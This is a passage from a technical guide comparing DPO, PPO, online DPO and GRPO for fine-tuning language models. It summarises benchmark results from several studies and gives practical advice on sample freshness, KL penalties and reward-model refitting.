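After one epoch of training on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the DPO model wrote many meaningless snippets and solved no problems. PPO needed careful tuning. With a batch size of 64 and no advantage normalisation, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half of what SFT achieved. Normalisation raised this to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Updating the reference model as a moving average of the policy added the last 2.1 points, so the best PPO run did not use a fixed reference. At 7 billion parameters, even tuned PPO did slightly worse than SFT.

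In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller difference on a broader set of tasks. They trained Tülu 2 13B on five preference datasets and averaged the scores over 11 benchmarks. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO. The SFT model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
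| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO in every row, but by only 0.7 points on average, while the choice of dataset changed DPO's score by 6.3 points. PPO's advantage was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters helped mostly with mathematics, raising accuracy on GSM8K from 53.0% to 58.0% but the overall average by just 0.6 points.

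Ivison and colleagues' results probably differ from Xu and colleagues' programming results because the rewards were different. Xu and colleagues ran PPO with test cases, which measure correctness nearly perfectly, while Ivison and colleagues used a reward model trained on the preference pairs. With ordinary preference data, improving the pairs is likely to help more than switching to PPO.

### Fresh samples or reinforcement learning?

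PPO differs from DPO in its loss, separate reward model, measured penalty and fresh samples, so we can't tell from these comparisons which difference matters. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept the loss fixed. They trained T5 models with IPO on four datasets, using either the original pairs or pairs sampled from the current policy. A preference model trained on the original pairs labelled the new ones.

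Tang and colleagues found that online runs generally won more often than offline runs at the same KL from the SFT model, and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The gap was clear on summaries and helpfulness and smaller on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena data. The offline results pooled a search over settings, while the online runs used one barely tuned configuration, so the comparison if anything favoured the offline method. Better control of distance from the SFT model can't explain the online runs' advantage at equal KL.

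Neither the wider range of online responses nor the poor quality of offline ones could explain the performance gap between online and offline training on its own, and larger policies didn't close it. Offline policies were better at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at writing good ones. Offline training did improve with data close to what the starting policy would write, which resembles the data from the first stage of online training.

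In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. They varied how fresh the samples were by changing how often the training code copied the latest policy to the model that generates the responses. In offline DPO, all responses came from the starting model. They trained separate models on mathematics, where a checker judged the answers, and on chat, where a reward model did. GPT-4o judged the chat benchmarks.

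| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, copy every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, copy every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Training on fresh samples brought large gains, especially in chat, while the choice between online DPO and GRPO made little difference. Online DPO scored 60.1 on Arena-Hard and GRPO scored 55.0, with GPT-4-1106 as the judge. In mathematics, copying the policy to the model that generates samples every 100 updates (58.9 on Math500) worked as well as copying it after every update. In chat, where the training set had only 1,000 prompts, training was too unstable with 100 updates between copies.

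These results seem to contradict Xu and colleagues' finding that iterative DPO fails on code. The difference probably comes from the source of the chosen responses. When none of the model's five programs for a problem was correct, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset, which the model might never have generated. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems. They also found that the log-probability of chosen responses didn't fall much, and that adding a likelihood term didn't help. This fits the earlier account of squeezing, in which lowering the probability of already unlikely responses does the most harm. Differences between mathematics and programming may also matter.

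Online DPO succeeds without a measured KL penalty, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from fresh samples. In mathematics, runs that never updated the reference model were more likely to collapse into very short answers than runs that did.

However, fresh samples didn't prevent narrowing. In mathematics, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell sharply under both online DPO and GRPO, and an entropy bonus didn't reliably stabilise it. Fresh samples also didn't protect skills outside the training task. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. A run that mixed chat and mathematics prompts reached 57.3 and also did slightly better in chat than the chat-only run.

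### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they need during training:

| Method | New samples | Models besides the policy | KL penalty on samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | None | Reference, or its stored log-probabilities | No |
| Hybrid Preference Optimization | Yes, without labels | Reference | Yes |
| Semi-online or online DPO | At least two per prompt, with scores | Reference, and a reward model or checker | No |
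| GRPO | A group per prompt, with scores | Reward model or checker, and a reference if there is a penalty | Optional |
| PPO | Yes, with scores | Reward model or checker, critic and reference | Usual |

Sampling is usually the slow part. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and another 8 for generating responses. Copying the policy to the generators less often lets them work through many prompts in parallel without waiting for each update. DPO also trains on only two responses per prompt, so it needs less memory than GRPO.

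Offline DPO is a reasonable first choice when the preference pairs resemble the model's own answers and the goal is better style or helpfulness. If its results are poor, improving the preference data should come before trying PPO. If the win rate peaks early and the KL keeps rising, Hybrid Preference Optimization is the smallest change from offline DPO, because it needs no judge.

Semi-online DPO is the next method to try for a team that has a trustworthy judge. It offers most of the benefit of online training, and a team already running DPO can add it by regenerating the preference pairs every 10 updates or so. There is little evidence that GRPO or PPO does better on average than semi-online DPO. They make more sense when a checker supplies the reward, when the team already has a well-tuned implementation, or when the policy has to stay within a stated distance of the reference.

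The KL penalty is worth keeping when a learned reward model supplies the scores or when the samples come from older copies of the policy. With a reliable checker and samples from the current policy, a very small β or no penalty may work better, provided the team separately tracks diversity and skills unrelated to the training task. If the run uses a penalty, the k1 estimator belongs in the reward.

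A learned reward model also needs refitting as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues collected new human labels during training and refitted the reward model. For Reddit summaries, judges preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained with a reward model fitted only to the original model's outputs. For simple changes of style, the new labels made no difference.

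The number of preference comparisons, M, gives a rough guide to the KL target. According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of the KL and log M. Beyond about log M nats, further movement from the reference model mostly exploits errors in the reward model. For 60,000 comparisons this is 11 nats, and ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3. If just 1% of the comparisons are relevant to a typical prompt, the figure for 60,000 falls to about 6.4 nats.

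Aouad and colleagues confirmed the pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons, but they used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of responses. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a PPO run may need a higher target. The target also depends on response length, because KL adds up over tokens. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats was for continuations of only 24 tokens. A practical approach is to try targets of about 5, 10 and 20 nats and choose between them by win rate on held-out prompts.
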